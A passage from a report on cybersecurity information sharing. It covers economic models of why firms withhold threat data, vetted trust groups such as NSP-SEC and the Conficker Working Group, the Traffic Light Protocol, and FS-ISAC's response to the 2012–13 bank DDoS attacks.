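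Firm 1 withholds what it knows because sharing would let Firm 2 cut its security budget, and Firm 1 benefits from that spending. Sharing does Firm 1 no direct harm in the model, and Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out leaks, damaged reputations and the customers a firm might win when its rival suffers a breach. If Firm 1's motive were the main obstacle to sharing, shielding companies from lawsuits or public records requests would not remove it. The mechanism is plausible for two close partners, but in a center with hundreds of members, one firm's reports would probably not change another's budget enough to matter.

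Even enforced sharing may not make firms more secure. When Gordon and colleagues try other functions for the probability of a breach, sharing sometimes improves security and sometimes worsens it. In one of their examples, a firm with 100 at stake cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 after it starts receiving information, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves far more than it adds to its expected loss. A government that promotes sharing to reduce breaches may therefore get lower security spending instead. Two firms compelled to share also spend less than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores how its spending protects the other.

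### Rivals and their customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, bring in the customers. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security, t, and how much security information to share, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Then they set their prices, p. Firm i sells

qᵢ = aᵢ − b₁pᵢ + b₂pⱼ + Bᵢ

where b₂ measures how readily customers treat the two products as substitutes. The last term is the effect of security on demand:

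Bᵢ = tᵢ − k·tⱼ + d·tⱼsⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Customers prefer a firm that invests in security, and k measures the loss of some customers to a rival that invests more. Customers also have more confidence in a firm that learns from a well-protected rival, and d measures that confidence. The function g is the cost of leaks. It rises with the firm's own sharing, because its breaches may become public, and falls with the rival's sharing, because the rival's customers may become alarmed and switch.

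Leaks were a concern at the time. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed the company's vulnerability reports to third parties. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

Firms in this model still share some information despite the leaks. If one firm shares more or invests more in security, the other's best response is to do more of both. Gordon and colleagues had found that shared information leads firms to spend less on security. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference to demand, because security and sharing in their model increase sales as well as saving money.

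They also find that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. When Firm 1 shares more, Firm 2's product becomes more attractive, so Firm 2 raises its price. Firm 1 can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. Firm 1 gains more from its rival's higher price when the products are closer substitutes. Larger firms also share more, because they earn the extra margin on more sales. The model predicts the most sharing among large firms with similar products, and frontier AI developers fit that description.

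If one firm joins an exchange first and commits to a level of sharing, both firms share more and earn more, through what Gal-Or and Ghose call tacit collusion. Customers pay for some of that gain. This finding is awkward for organizations whose members already worried about antitrust law. Even so, firms share less than would be best for society, and a publicly funded exchange would have to offer them an extra incentive.

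These results depend on d being positive. If customers take sharing as a sign of trouble, so that d is negative, neither firm shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose argue that d should be positive for the information technology ISAC, because its members included security vendors such as Symantec, whose corporate customers care how good the products are. A positive d is harder to believe for a bank, because few depositors know what their bank posts to an exchange, and those who found out might well conclude that it had been attacked.

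### Firms that depend on each other

A breach at one company can expose another that is connected to it. *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (Hausken, 2007) models this interdependence between two firms under attack, with US telecommunications as an example. In the model, firms share more and spend more on security as they become more interdependent, since helping the other firm partly protects their own. Both sharing and spending first rise and then fall as the attack grows, presumably because a minor attack does not justify the effort and an overwhelming one succeeds despite it.

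Because firms free-ride even when they are interdependent, Hausken adds a planner who can set the level of sharing, security spending or both. When the planner controls only one of these, the firms free-ride on the other. For example, if an authority could compel companies to share but not to protect themselves, they would spend less on protection. A planner who decides at the same time as the firms demands an unreasonable amount of sharing. One who commits first sets a more moderate level, but Hausken considers this realistic only if the firms respect the planner highly.

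The early record of the ISACs gives the model mixed support. Electric utilities, which share a grid, reported incidents to the FBI's center, but the telecommunications center at first did not. Neither fact is a proper test, because the model concerns what firms share with each other rather than with the government.

### Five firms, once and repeatedly

In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) study only whether a firm will disclose what it knows, leaving out prices and security budgets. In their simplest model, each disclosure brings every other firm a benefit G and the discloser a loss L, which covers staff time, damage to reputation and any business that goes to competitors. If z other firms disclose, a firm's payoff is zG − L if it also discloses and zG if it doesn't.

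Take five firms, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3:

| Other firms that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

A firm earns 3 more by withholding than by disclosing, whatever the others do. If only one firm withholds, the other four lose a total of 8. If the firms meet only once, nobody discloses and everyone earns nothing, although each would have earned 5 if all had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

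Members of an exchange usually deal with each other many times, however. Suppose that if any firm withholds, the others never share again. A firm that keeps sharing earns 5 in every period. One that withholds earns 8 once and nothing afterwards. The choice depends on how much the firm cares about the future, which economists express as a weight δ between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, and a payoff of 1 in the period after that is worth δ². The weight is low if managers are impatient, or if they expect to leave the exchange or see it close. The steady stream of 5s is worth 5/(1 − δ), so sharing is the better choice when

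5/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means δ ≥ 3/8.

If disclosure costs 6 instead of 3, a sharing firm earns only 2 per period, while the temptation is still 8. The required weight doubles to 3/4. Measures that reduce disclosure cost, such as legal protection or anonymity, therefore help in this model by letting less patient firms keep cooperating. They would have no effect in the model of Gordon and colleagues, where disclosure was already free.

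For N firms, the general condition is δ ≥ L/((N − 1)G), which suggests that sharing should be easier in large groups. With thirteen firms in the example, the threshold drops to 1/8. Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviews suggested the opposite. One explanation is that reports overlap, as they would if many firms saw the same attack. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider a version in which each additional report adds less. If four reports are worth only 5 in total instead of 8, the threshold for five firms rises from 3/8 to 3/5. Large groups also have more people who might leak, and a firm that shares nothing is harder to notice.

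### Telling who withheld

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the other firms notice at once when someone withholds. Firms join an exchange because they cannot see into each other's networks. If they notice each act of withholding with probability q, the threshold becomes 3/(3 + 5q), which is 3/8 if they always notice and about 0.86 if they notice one time in ten. At one time in ten, a defector collects 8 per period for an average of ten periods before anyone reacts. If disclosure also costs 6, the threshold rises to about 0.97, and hardly any firm would be patient enough to keep sharing.

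Observers can also wrongly suspect honest firms. If each honest firm has a 5% chance of looking dishonest in any period, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 23%. If the group stopped sharing forever at the first suspicion, sharing would probably end within a few periods, even if nobody had cheated.

Naghizadeh and Liu allow for both kinds of error, assuming that observers catch a concealing firm more than half the time and wrongly suspect an honest one less than half the time. Instead of permanent collapse, they use penalties that shift future benefits from the suspect to the other firms, so the group as a whole loses little. Penalties can be smaller when observers are more accurate. The observer might be a government body or a research group that publishes ratings of how fully each firm discloses. Without such an observer, three or more firms can pool their private suspicions.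 To keep them honest, the rules must ensure that what a firm says about the others doesn't affect its own future payoff. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full disclosure under either arrangement.

Naghizadeh and Liu's proof does not establish how much patience is enough, or how that amount depends on the observers' accuracy. It also assumes that observation is free. The rule for pooling suspicions gives a firm no reason to lie about its peers, but the basic version gives it no reason to tell the truth either.

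Another difficulty is that a firm that shares no information may have none to share. Officials at the telecommunications ISAC said this of their members, and an outside monitor could have checked that claim only by inspecting the members' records.

### Membership rules and audits

An exchange could expel a member that withholds information. In the five-firm example, this punishes the defector as much as ending all sharing would, while the remaining four firms still earn 3 each per period. But the exchange still has to detect the withholding, and sharing is harder to sustain in a smaller group. Four firms need to place a weight of at least 1/2 on the next period to keep sharing, three need at least 3/4, and two would each lose by sharing.

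Fees are a more common membership rule, but they did not reward sharing at the financial sector's FS-ISAC. In *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, Liu, Zafar and Au (2013) model two firms that each divide a fixed security budget between technology and membership. If membership is free, at most one firm shares and the other free-rides. The firm that shares is the one with more to protect relative to its disclosure cost. If fees and access both rise with a firm's assets, even the firm with more to gain may leave the sharing to the other. If firms pay for the amount of information they request, and the center raises its prices in line with the amount it has collected, neither firm shares anything. These fees depend on a member's assets or requests, not on how much it shares. Tying fees to contributions would fix that, but the center would have to know how much each member could have contributed.

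Auditors could in principle find out, but they would need access to the incident records that firms most want to keep private, and somebody would have to pay them. Their mistakes would also harm honest members, who might then leave.

### Insurance in place of dues

Liu and colleagues propose a scheme that would not require measuring what each member shares. FS-ISAC would replace its dues with an insurance premium equal to the average expected breach loss across all members. Members would get full access to shared information and, if they suffered a breach, compensation, which would be reduced if the fund ran short. Since any member's losses would raise everybody's premium, each firm would have a reason to help the others avoid them. Liu and colleagues calculate that members would share as much as a planner acting for the whole group would want.

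Pooling the losses also weakens each firm's reason to protect itself. In a group of 100, a firm bears only a hundredth of the losses that its precautions prevent, so by the model's equations, a dollar of security spending would have to prevent $100 of expected losses to be worthwhile for the firm. Liu and colleagues reject another remedy, large fines paid to the victims of attacks, partly because compensated firms might neglect their defenses. The same objection seems to apply to their insurance plan.

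Small banks might also pay more than they gained, because the premium reflects the average member's losses and large banks have more to lose. Liu and colleagues propose that large banks pay small ones half the difference between their expected losses without insurance, but large banks would have to agree to this. A simulation of 100 firms over ten years compares losses with and without the plan. It assumes that insured members share and that their sharing reduces breaches, so it cannot show whether real banks would behave that way.

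The insurer would also have to estimate the losses to set a premium. According to *From Cyber Risk Transfer to Resilience* (2026), cyber risk is still hard for insurers to assess, partly because firms share little usable threat information. The plan would therefore need some of the information it is supposed to get firms to share.

### Charges, subsidies and mandates

Gordon and colleagues suggest that an exchange charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer. It would then pay back a fixed sum, equal to the losses it would expect if all members shared fully and spent the right amount on security. If they did, the charges and repayments would balance on average, but a firm that withheld a useful warning would pay in full for the losses this caused other members. To set the sums, the exchange would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk. A member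 could also owe millions for a breach it could not have prevented. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about fines, which they expect would discourage firms from joining.

A subsidy requires less of the members. In the five-firm example, a payment of slightly more than 3 per disclosure would make sharing the better choice even if the firms met only once. The five disclosures would produce benefits of 40 and cost the public a little over 15. But it is hard to know what the money has bought, because a firm could collect the payment for trivial reports and withhold the damaging ones. Gordon and colleagues warn that a badly designed incentive could even encourage breaches, and want closer auditing of what members report.

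Governments can also make reporting compulsory. In 2015, the Congressional Research Service found that some industry leaders favored a mandate, while other experts worried about its cost to businesses and taxpayers. *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models the relationship between an authority and the firms that must report to it. According to Naghizadeh and Liu's summary, an earlier version of that work found that a mandate backed by audits and sanctions benefits society only under certain conditions, including high interdependence and low disclosure costs. A mandate may therefore work worst where firms have the strongest reasons not to report.

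Böhme and Laube (2015) also found, in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, that a reporting mandate may shift firms' spending from detecting breaches to preventing them, depending on how the authority enforces it. More prevention is welcome, but a firm that has to report every breach it finds has less reason to look for them, and it can't warn others about attacks it doesn't detect.

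### What the models take for granted

*Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Böhme and Laube, 2017) surveyed this literature and found that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial, often without empirical validation. The criticism applies to the model of Gordon and colleagues, in which any knowledge a firm receives lowers its risk, and to that of Naghizadeh and Liu, in which every disclosure is worth something to everyone else. But an alert that arrives five months late would be worth nothing to Bank B and might waste an analyst's afternoon. If G in the five-firm example fell below 3/4, each firm would be worse off with universal sharing than with no sharing at all.

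The models also treat firms as more alike than they are. Naghizadeh and Liu give every firm the same costs and ability to help, but in practice threat information tends to come from firms with advanced security teams. Such a firm may keep sharing with members who give little back, if the few that do reciprocate are useful enough. That decision would look irrational in the five-firm example, where everyone expects sharing to end after a single defection.

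Practitioners have made little use of this work. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to cybersecurity and wrote that, to their knowledge, hardly anyone uses such methods in practice. The basic argument about free-riding could still be right, but the more elaborate remedies have had little practical testing.

Finally, each firm in these models makes a single decision for all its employees. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that people in member companies also share informally, through personal relationships, but leave this out because they consider it unpredictable and short-lived. This may be a large omission, because a security analyst who has worked with a counterpart at another bank for years is more likely than any rating system to notice when that person is holding something back.

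## Vetted trust groups and the Traffic Light Protocol

In the early 2000s, security engineers began to organize their personal contacts into private online groups. People join as individuals, and Sedenberg and Dempsey note that they keep their membership when they change jobs, but an ISAC usually admits companies or institutions. The private groups also have a narrower purpose, which is to stop attacks in progress.

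When an attacker floods a website with traffic, the flood crosses several internet providers' networks, and each provider has to filter its own part. According to Kaeo's *Inter Network Cooperation*, a set of training slides from 2014, the engineers who could do the filtering in 2002 often couldn't find each other, even when their networks were directly connected.

That September, a message to the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) announced nsp-security, a closed mailing list for the security staff of network service providers. The founders planned to use it to discuss procedures and to track and stop attacks in progress (NANOG, *NSP Security List*, 2002). John Kristoff (2010) wrote that the list grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier private channels.

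The list was still new when the Slammer worm clogged network links around the world in January 2003. Kaeo credits its members with reporting the worm first, analyzing its traffic and working out how to contain it, and writes that official response teams got their alert from the list. Kaeo's slides promote such groups, so this account may be flattering, but it is plausible because providers could see the congestion on their own equipment before anyone else knew the cause.

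### Admission and expulsion

The rules posted on the public page of nsp-security (NSP-SEC) require applicants to work in operational security and have the authority to act against an attack on their network. An applicant sends the moderators a job description, a round-the-clock phone number and references. If the moderators are satisfied, they send the applicant's biography to the whole list. Two members must vouch for the applicant, at least one of them from outside the applicant's company, and anyone else on the list has 48 hours to raise concerns privately. The moderators then decide whether to admit the applicant.

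Members can also complain about existing members. The moderators remove anything that identifies the complainant and give the accused 72 hours to reply. Expulsion requires a majority of the moderators. Because people change jobs, the moderators re-vet some members from time to time. Each member under review needs two new approvals, which cannot come from others in the same round of review.

Operations Security Trust (Ops-Trust) doesn't accept applications. Instead, members nominate people they already work with. The software it built to manage this process grew into Trident, which other groups can use. According to Trident's *Trust Group Member Activities*, a member who vouches for someone must confirm that they have met the person more than once, trust them to take action, and are willing to "share membership fate". If the group expels the newcomer for a breach of trust, it may also expel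 the member who vouched for them.

A few formal centers have similar procedures. At REN-ISAC, which serves research and education, existing members get at least six business days to evaluate each person an institution nominates.

These rules address free-riding more directly than membership fees do. Kaeo sums up the principle as "If you do not contribute, you do not get to participate." NSP-SEC discourages people who only read, and asks members to acknowledge when they have acted on a report. Operators can also tell who is withholding more easily than most firms can, because the victim can see the result when a provider filters an attack. But a member's silence is still ambiguous. The moderators say it often means that the member isn't using the information or doesn't need it, though they accept that laws or company policies prevent some members from posting and that these members may be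 helping in private. Silence could also mean that a member is hiding a break-in at their own company, which would be hard to distinguish from the other cases.

The shared-fate rule gives members a reason to choose carefully whom they vouch for and to watch the newcomer afterwards. But members who discover that someone they vouched for has leaked something may keep quiet, because they could lose their own place by reporting it.

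To prevent leaks, NSP-SEC forbids members to forward a message, even to colleagues, without the author's permission. It also forbids them to use the contents for commercial gain. Kristoff acknowledged in 2010 that a few messages had leaked anyway. Larger groups are at greater risk of leaks. Trident reports that at least two people interviewed for a 2015 workshop said trust noticeably declines at about 100 members. Ops-Trust, however, has many times that number. Large groups can partly compensate by opening a smaller list for a single incident and closing it afterwards.

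### The Conficker Working Group

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released weeks earlier. It linked them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. SRI International, a research institute, estimated that the worm had infected between 1 and 1.5 million computers by late December. The best account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned study for the Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so its judgments are largely the members' own.

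Each day, every infected machine generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these names to take control of the machines. The names looked random, but researchers who took the program apart could calculate future lists. If they registered all 250 names first, the machines would contact the researchers' servers. These servers, called sinkholes, recorded which computers connected.

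At first a few researchers bought the domain names one by one with their own money. An earlier campaign of this kind, against the Srizbi botnet, had failed because it cost too much. On January 28, 2009, the Shadowserver Foundation, a group that tracks botnets, set up a mailing list for the effort. Nearly all its members knew each other, and some met a few days later at a conference on domain name security in Atlanta. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, agreed to waive its fees. Three companies managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, so a handful of people could arrange much of the blocking. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the names under .cn.

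The author answered with a version known as Conficker C. From April 1, it would generate 50,000 names a day with 116 endings, 110 of them belonging to countries and territories. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries, the organizations that manage these endings, to block the names. Some registries wanted court orders before blocking a name that someone already owned, and a few said the request would break domestic rules. Most cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked every name.

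The group had already made a serious mistake in March, when its members failed to register two or three of the earlier worm's domain names (the study gives both figures). This let more machines download the new version. In total, nearly a million computers upgraded.

All but one of those interviewed still considered the group at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. It kept Conficker's author from commanding the millions of machines that ran older versions, but he could still reach those running Conficker C, which could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. On April 8 he used this route to install another malicious program and scareware, software that frightens people into paying for useless protection. Nobody had identified him by the time of the study, so it is hard to say whether he had ever planned anything worse.

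Members considered the clean-up of infected computers their biggest failure. At least five million remained infected, and some interviewees called this part of the effort an "absolute failure". A registry could block a domain name worldwide, but cleaning the computers depended on internet providers and on millions of owners who belonged to no trust group and had often ignored the original patch.

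The group included rival antivirus vendors and competing registries. The study found that people joined out of altruism and fear of being left out, and to gain publicity, professional contacts and research data. Sharing also posed little risk to their reputations, because they were describing a common enemy rather than their own break-ins, and Microsoft had already published the flaw that the worm exploited. The sinkhole data was the most valuable information they shared, because a company that knew which networks had infected machines could sell them clean-up services. The group moved these records to the Georgia Institute of Technology, which members regarded as neutral, and wrote agreements about who could use them.

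By late March the main list had grown to at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author might be reading it. The group split into subgroups for tasks such as analyzing the worm and registering names, while about a dozen people made the main decisions. Members praised this change but said the subgroups lost track of each other's work.

US-CERT, the US government's response team, joined the list only in mid-March, and most members who discussed the subject said that government officials took information and gave none back. Some officials presented the members' research word for word in classified briefings without naming the source. Members found this disrespectful. It also meant that an analyst who wanted a second opinion could get his own finding back from the government and mistake it for independent confirmation.

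### The volunteer league of 2020

On March 14, 2020, as criminals began exploiting the pandemic, volunteers founded the COVID-19 CTI League (for "cyber threat intelligence") to protect hospitals. Joseph Menn (2020) of Reuters reported later that month that it had nearly 400 members. According to the league's first report (CTI League, 2020), published in April, it had more than 1,400 members in 76 countries. The league's managers vetted every volunteer, but with membership growing so fast, they can hardly have relied on long acquaintance the way Ops-Trust does. About one member in ten worked for a government body, and others came from national response teams and the health sector.

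A CTI League volunteer who found a fake hospital website could request its removal, flag it for hospitals to block, or refer the case to the police or a national response team. The league reported that its volunteers requested 2,833 removals in the first month. On its website, the league makes the stronger claim that it "helped lawfully take down" the same number of assets. It later assembled 28 experts to respond to a coordinated attack on hospitals.

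A larger group, the Cyber Threat Coalition, relied more on checking data. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that it had about 3,000 contributors and ran incoming indicators through security products from about 70 vendors. The coalition added a domain to a public blocklist if at least ten products flagged it as malicious, and volunteers manually checked domains flagged by five to nine. This method requires much less personal trust, because a false report from a stranger would probably fail these checks. It would not work for a hospital's account of its own break-in, which no antivirus product can confirm.

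### What informality costs

A group built on personal ties depends on particular people. In January 2025, Barry Greene announced the retirement of nsp-security after more than two decades. He explained that many members were retiring and those who remained were too busy to run it, as quoted by John Fraizer (2025) on the NANOG list. By then, other groups had taken over much of the work. The Conficker volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs elsewhere, suffered from burnout within months. One never started a six-month task because nobody expected the campaign to last that long. Another thought a different botnet, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker. Several members said the group should have had a small paid staff.

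Relying on personal ties also shuts out capable strangers. In 2010 William Pitcock complained on the NANOG list that a newcomer had almost no chance of meeting the "trusted people". Gadi Evron (2010) replied that getting connected and earning trust was simply a process. DNS-OARC, an association for operators of the domain name system, required three vouches for each new member when it started a trust group of about 25 people on Ops-Trust's platform. It was more considerate than Evron, explaining that someone without an invitation might just not be well enough known yet. Greene (2025) advised newcomers to apply to a network security group within FIRST or to take an active part in NANOG's security sessions. Exclusion can also hurt the group. One researcher joined the Conficker effort more than a month late, explaining that "nobody invited us".

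Nobody outside these groups supervises them, although some of their decisions affect outsiders. When Conficker's list included a domain name that somebody already owned, the group investigated the website, and the registry shut it down if the group couldn't verify that it was legitimate. According to the study, there were few wrongful shutdowns and the group reversed them quickly. Still, a small shop owner whose website was shut down would hardly have known whom to contact.

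The CTI League took on a more contentious subject in April 2020, when it began tracking disinformation about the pandemic. Its examples included campaigns that encouraged people to attend rallies or defy stay-at-home orders. Some of this may have endangered public health, but it was also political speech, and volunteers working alongside government officials had decided to monitor it. The Conficker group, by contrast, had discussed taking on other threats but decided to stick to one worm.

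Informal groups also lack legal protection. ISACs typically use contracts to limit what members may pass on, while the small groups rely on rules of conduct and personal relationships. People fighting the Conficker worm worried that antitrust law might apply to their cooperation and anti-hacking laws to their defensive work. Vetting doesn't reduce these legal risks for members or their employers.

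### The Traffic Light Protocol

Even people who trust each other need to know how far they may pass something on. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) gives them a shorthand for this. It came from a British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, and spread among response teams during the 2000s. Don Stikvoort (2009), in *ISTLP*, adapted it for a European network of teams. In his version, guests had to leave the room before members discussed anything marked red. FIRST published a common standard in 2016 and version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and a stricter form of amber:

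| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organization's clients if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

"Clients" here are those who receive cybersecurity services from the organization. If the source does not define the "community", recipients should assume it means people who work in cyber defense. TLP:CLEAR replaced the older label TLP:WHITE.

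Take the water utility that found a stranger logged in to its pump computer. Its security manager phones an analyst at the water sector's ISAC and says the call is RED, because the weakness that let the intruder in hasn't been fixed. The analyst can give advice but may not repeat what the manager said to anyone, even a colleague.

The next day the utility sends the center a written report labeled AMBER, which omits the utility's name and any description of its network. The center's management may pass the report to members that need it. One member, a regional company, also provides network security for three small towns' waterworks, and it may forward the report to them because they are its clients. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) advises organizations in this position to change the label to AMBER+STRICT first, so that the towns will not send the report any further.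 If every recipient could pass an AMBER report to its clients as AMBER, and they to theirs, it would soon circulate as widely as a GREEN one.

The center now wants to warn electric utilities that use the same remote-access program. Recipients may share information with fewer people than its label allows, but they need the source's permission to share it more widely, so the center asks the first utility. The utility agrees to a shorter GREEN version that contains the intruder's internet address and the name of the program. When the program's maker releases a fix, the utility approves a CLEAR notice for the center's public website, which advises users to install the update and doesn't mention the break-in.

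Each wider audience has received less information that could embarrass the utility or help another intruder. TLP thus makes disclosure less risky, since a firm can tell a few people a great deal without agreeing to tell everyone. But it can also keep information from people who need it. CISA interprets AMBER to mean that a waterworks may not show a report to an outside security company it has hired without the source's permission, even if only that company can act on it. The source can prevent this problem by adding a sentence that permits such sharing.

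An AI developer would have a similar problem. If a researcher sent it an AMBER report about a jailbreak, the developer would need the researcher's permission to warn hospitals that use its model. The hospitals are its customers, but they are not "clients" in FIRST's sense unless the developer also provides them with cybersecurity services.

FIRST's definitions leave some room for disagreement. FIRST says an "organization" can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing group, which seems to allow an ISAC to send an AMBER+STRICT report to all its members. But CISA says the ISAC's management must ask the source first. A cautious source would choose a label and also write out who may see the report.

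### Enforcement, law and automated feeds

TLP is "not legally binding", according to CISA, but organizations can write its labels into a contract. A recipient who ignores a label risks losing the source's trust and perhaps a place in the group. That threat is serious in a group of 30 people who depend on each other's warnings, but weaker on a list of several hundred, where the source may never learn who leaked.

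TLP labels also don't cancel existing obligations. FIRST says that TLP is not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A RED label alone won't stop a journalist from obtaining a report sent to a public agency, though the 2002 law on infrastructure information might. CISA says that TLP does not override the 2015 Act, which requires federal agencies to share certain threat indicators with one another.

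Recipients' own duties can limit what members should share. Trident warns members never to upload leaked documents marked secret or top secret, even if they are already public. Members with government security clearances would have to report the files, and cleared staff would then have to remove them from the system.

TLP governs who receives information but places few limits on what they do with it. CISA confirms that a security company may use an AMBER+STRICT report to protect its customers as long as it doesn't show them the report. For example, it could block the intruder's address on their networks. A group that wants to forbid commercial use, as nsp-security did, needs a separate rule. Members can also combine TLP with the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it.

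FIRST designed the labels mainly for communication between people, and it leaves the designers of automated exchanges to decide how their software should carry them. One common method is to attach the label to each record as a tag, which the receiving software checks before passing the record on. Bank B's mail filter could safely load an AMBER+STRICT address, because blocking an email doesn't reveal the report behind it. But if the bank's software also sends its records to others, it may send them to clients who should not have them. This could happen if the software was written for the first version of TLP, which has no rule for AMBER+STRICT, and treats the label as ordinary AMBER. Even up-to-date software can check only whether a recipient is a client, so someone still has to decide in advance which clients need to know.

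## FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center

The financial industry founded its Information Sharing and Analysis Center, FS-ISAC, in 1999, a year after Clinton's directive. In its first years, the center kept its members' information from the government and failed to pass on what it knew about the ILOVEYOU virus. Specialists now usually call it the most mature of the ISACs, and it has much more money and staff than most of the others. A long series of attacks on American banks tested the center in 2012 and 2013.

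### Members and money

In *Testimony of Doug Johnson* (2014), a member of FS-ISAC's board told the Senate that the center had grown from under 100 members to over 4,700. In *Testimony of Bill Nelson* (2018), its chief executive put the number at about 7,000 in 44 countries. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* gives a lower figure of more than 5,000 firms, but across 75 countries. The center may have changed what it counts, so these numbers are not a reliable measure of its growth.

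According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, FS-ISAC's annual revenue rose from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million in 2024, when it spent $45.9 million. Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*, which reproduces the 2024 filing, shows 113 employees and lists 33 staff abroad. The money comes from members, sponsors and partners. The center received no grants or donations in 2024, so it couldn't lose its income to a federal decision, as MS-ISAC did. But it lost about $13.5 million in total between 2018 and 2021, and at the end of 2020 its liabilities exceeded its assets.

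### Tiers and circles of trust

Dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which the center judges by criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023). There are nine tiers, from S for the largest firms down to 8. The larger firms get more access and control:

| Tier | Logins to the intelligence platform | Automated feed of indicators | Vote for the board |
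|---|---|---|---|
| S to 3 | Unlimited for S, then 100, 75 and 50 | Included | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | Extra fee | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | 10 and 4 | Extra fee | No |
| 7 and 8 | 3 and 1 | Not listed | No |

In the phishing example, Bank B's mail filter loaded Bank A's addresses automatically. A bank in the bottom two tiers would probably have had to enter them by hand. But FS-ISAC offers every tier its secure chat, help during an incident and most of its exercises.

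Thousands of firms can't all know each other, so the center divides them into what Nelson calls "circles of trust". Some circles are for people with the same job, such as heads of security, and others are for one type of institution. The largest serves community banks and credit unions. Members can submit reports anonymously through a website. A firm under attack can get help under TLP:RED.

Analysts in Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States staff FS-ISAC's intelligence desk around the clock. When something urgent happens, the center holds an emergency call; one had over 3,000 participants. The center activated its plan for major incidents 28 times in 2023, according to its *Year in Review* for that year.

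The center has run exercises since 2010. In the fall of 2012, 446 institutions took part in a paper exercise that simulated attacks, including fraudulent wire transfers and floods of traffic to their websites. The Green Sheet reported that the institutions participated anonymously and that the center published only combined results. A bank could therefore learn that it was less prepared than its peers without them finding out.

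### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

By then the real attacks had begun. They were denial-of-service attacks, which send a website so much traffic that its customers can't get through. On September 18, 2012, a group calling itself the Cyber Fighters of Izz ad-Din al-Qassam announced online that it would attack two American financial institutions in retaliation for an anti-Islamic video. By October 11 attackers had hit ten institutions, according to *Financial Sector Cyber Security*, an FBI briefing. At least four had trouble keeping their websites up or lost them for a time.

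The campaign lasted until about May 2013. In March 2016 federal prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They alleged in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* that the attacks hit 46 companies over more than 176 days, beginning sporadically in late 2011. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars defending against the attacks, and hundreds of thousands of customers couldn't reach their accounts online. The attackers did not steal customer data.

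The attack traffic came from thousands of hijacked web servers that did not disguise their addresses. When one bank shared those addresses, the others could block them, and hosting companies could use the list to clean the servers. The banks also told each other what the traffic looked like and which defenses had failed. In American Banker's *Security Incidents Forge A Band of Brothers*, Nelson describes a bank that, as soon as it found out it was under attack, joined a group that was "sharing intimate details." He wanted these groups to be small, because a call with 400 or 500 people would get nothing done.

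According to SecurityWeek's *Brobot*, an opinion piece from about mid-2013, participants at first shared too little information, sent it late or to the wrong people, and sometimes reported servers that weren't attacking anyone. Most of the information went by email, so someone had to be at a desk to read it and act on it. Some groups did not allow members to act on the information at all. On October 19, a month into the campaign, a trade group working with FS-ISAC published general advice for banks and their customers. Financial Services Roundtable's *Cyber Attacks* (2012) counted 14 large institutions that the attackers had hit or threatened by that date.

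The government could be even slower to share information. Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Info on DDoS attacks* reproduces an FBI alert that came with a spreadsheet of 7,761 attacking addresses in 111 countries. By the time the FBI sent it, the attackers had targeted 50 institutions in over 200 attacks. SecurityWeek reported that Richard McFeely, an FBI official, admitted the bureau had been "terrible" at keeping companies informed about its investigations.

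### Did sharing help?

The FBI briefing contains some evidence that early warnings helped. On September 27, an attack of 5 gigabits per second was enough to cut off one institution's website. On October 8, the FBI warned three institutions in advance. Over the next three days, attackers hit three new targets, one of them with up to 77 gigabits per second, and none lost its main website. The dates suggest that these were the same three institutions, but the briefing doesn't confirm it. The targets had also had three weeks to watch the attacks on other banks, and the warning came from the FBI, not FS-ISAC.

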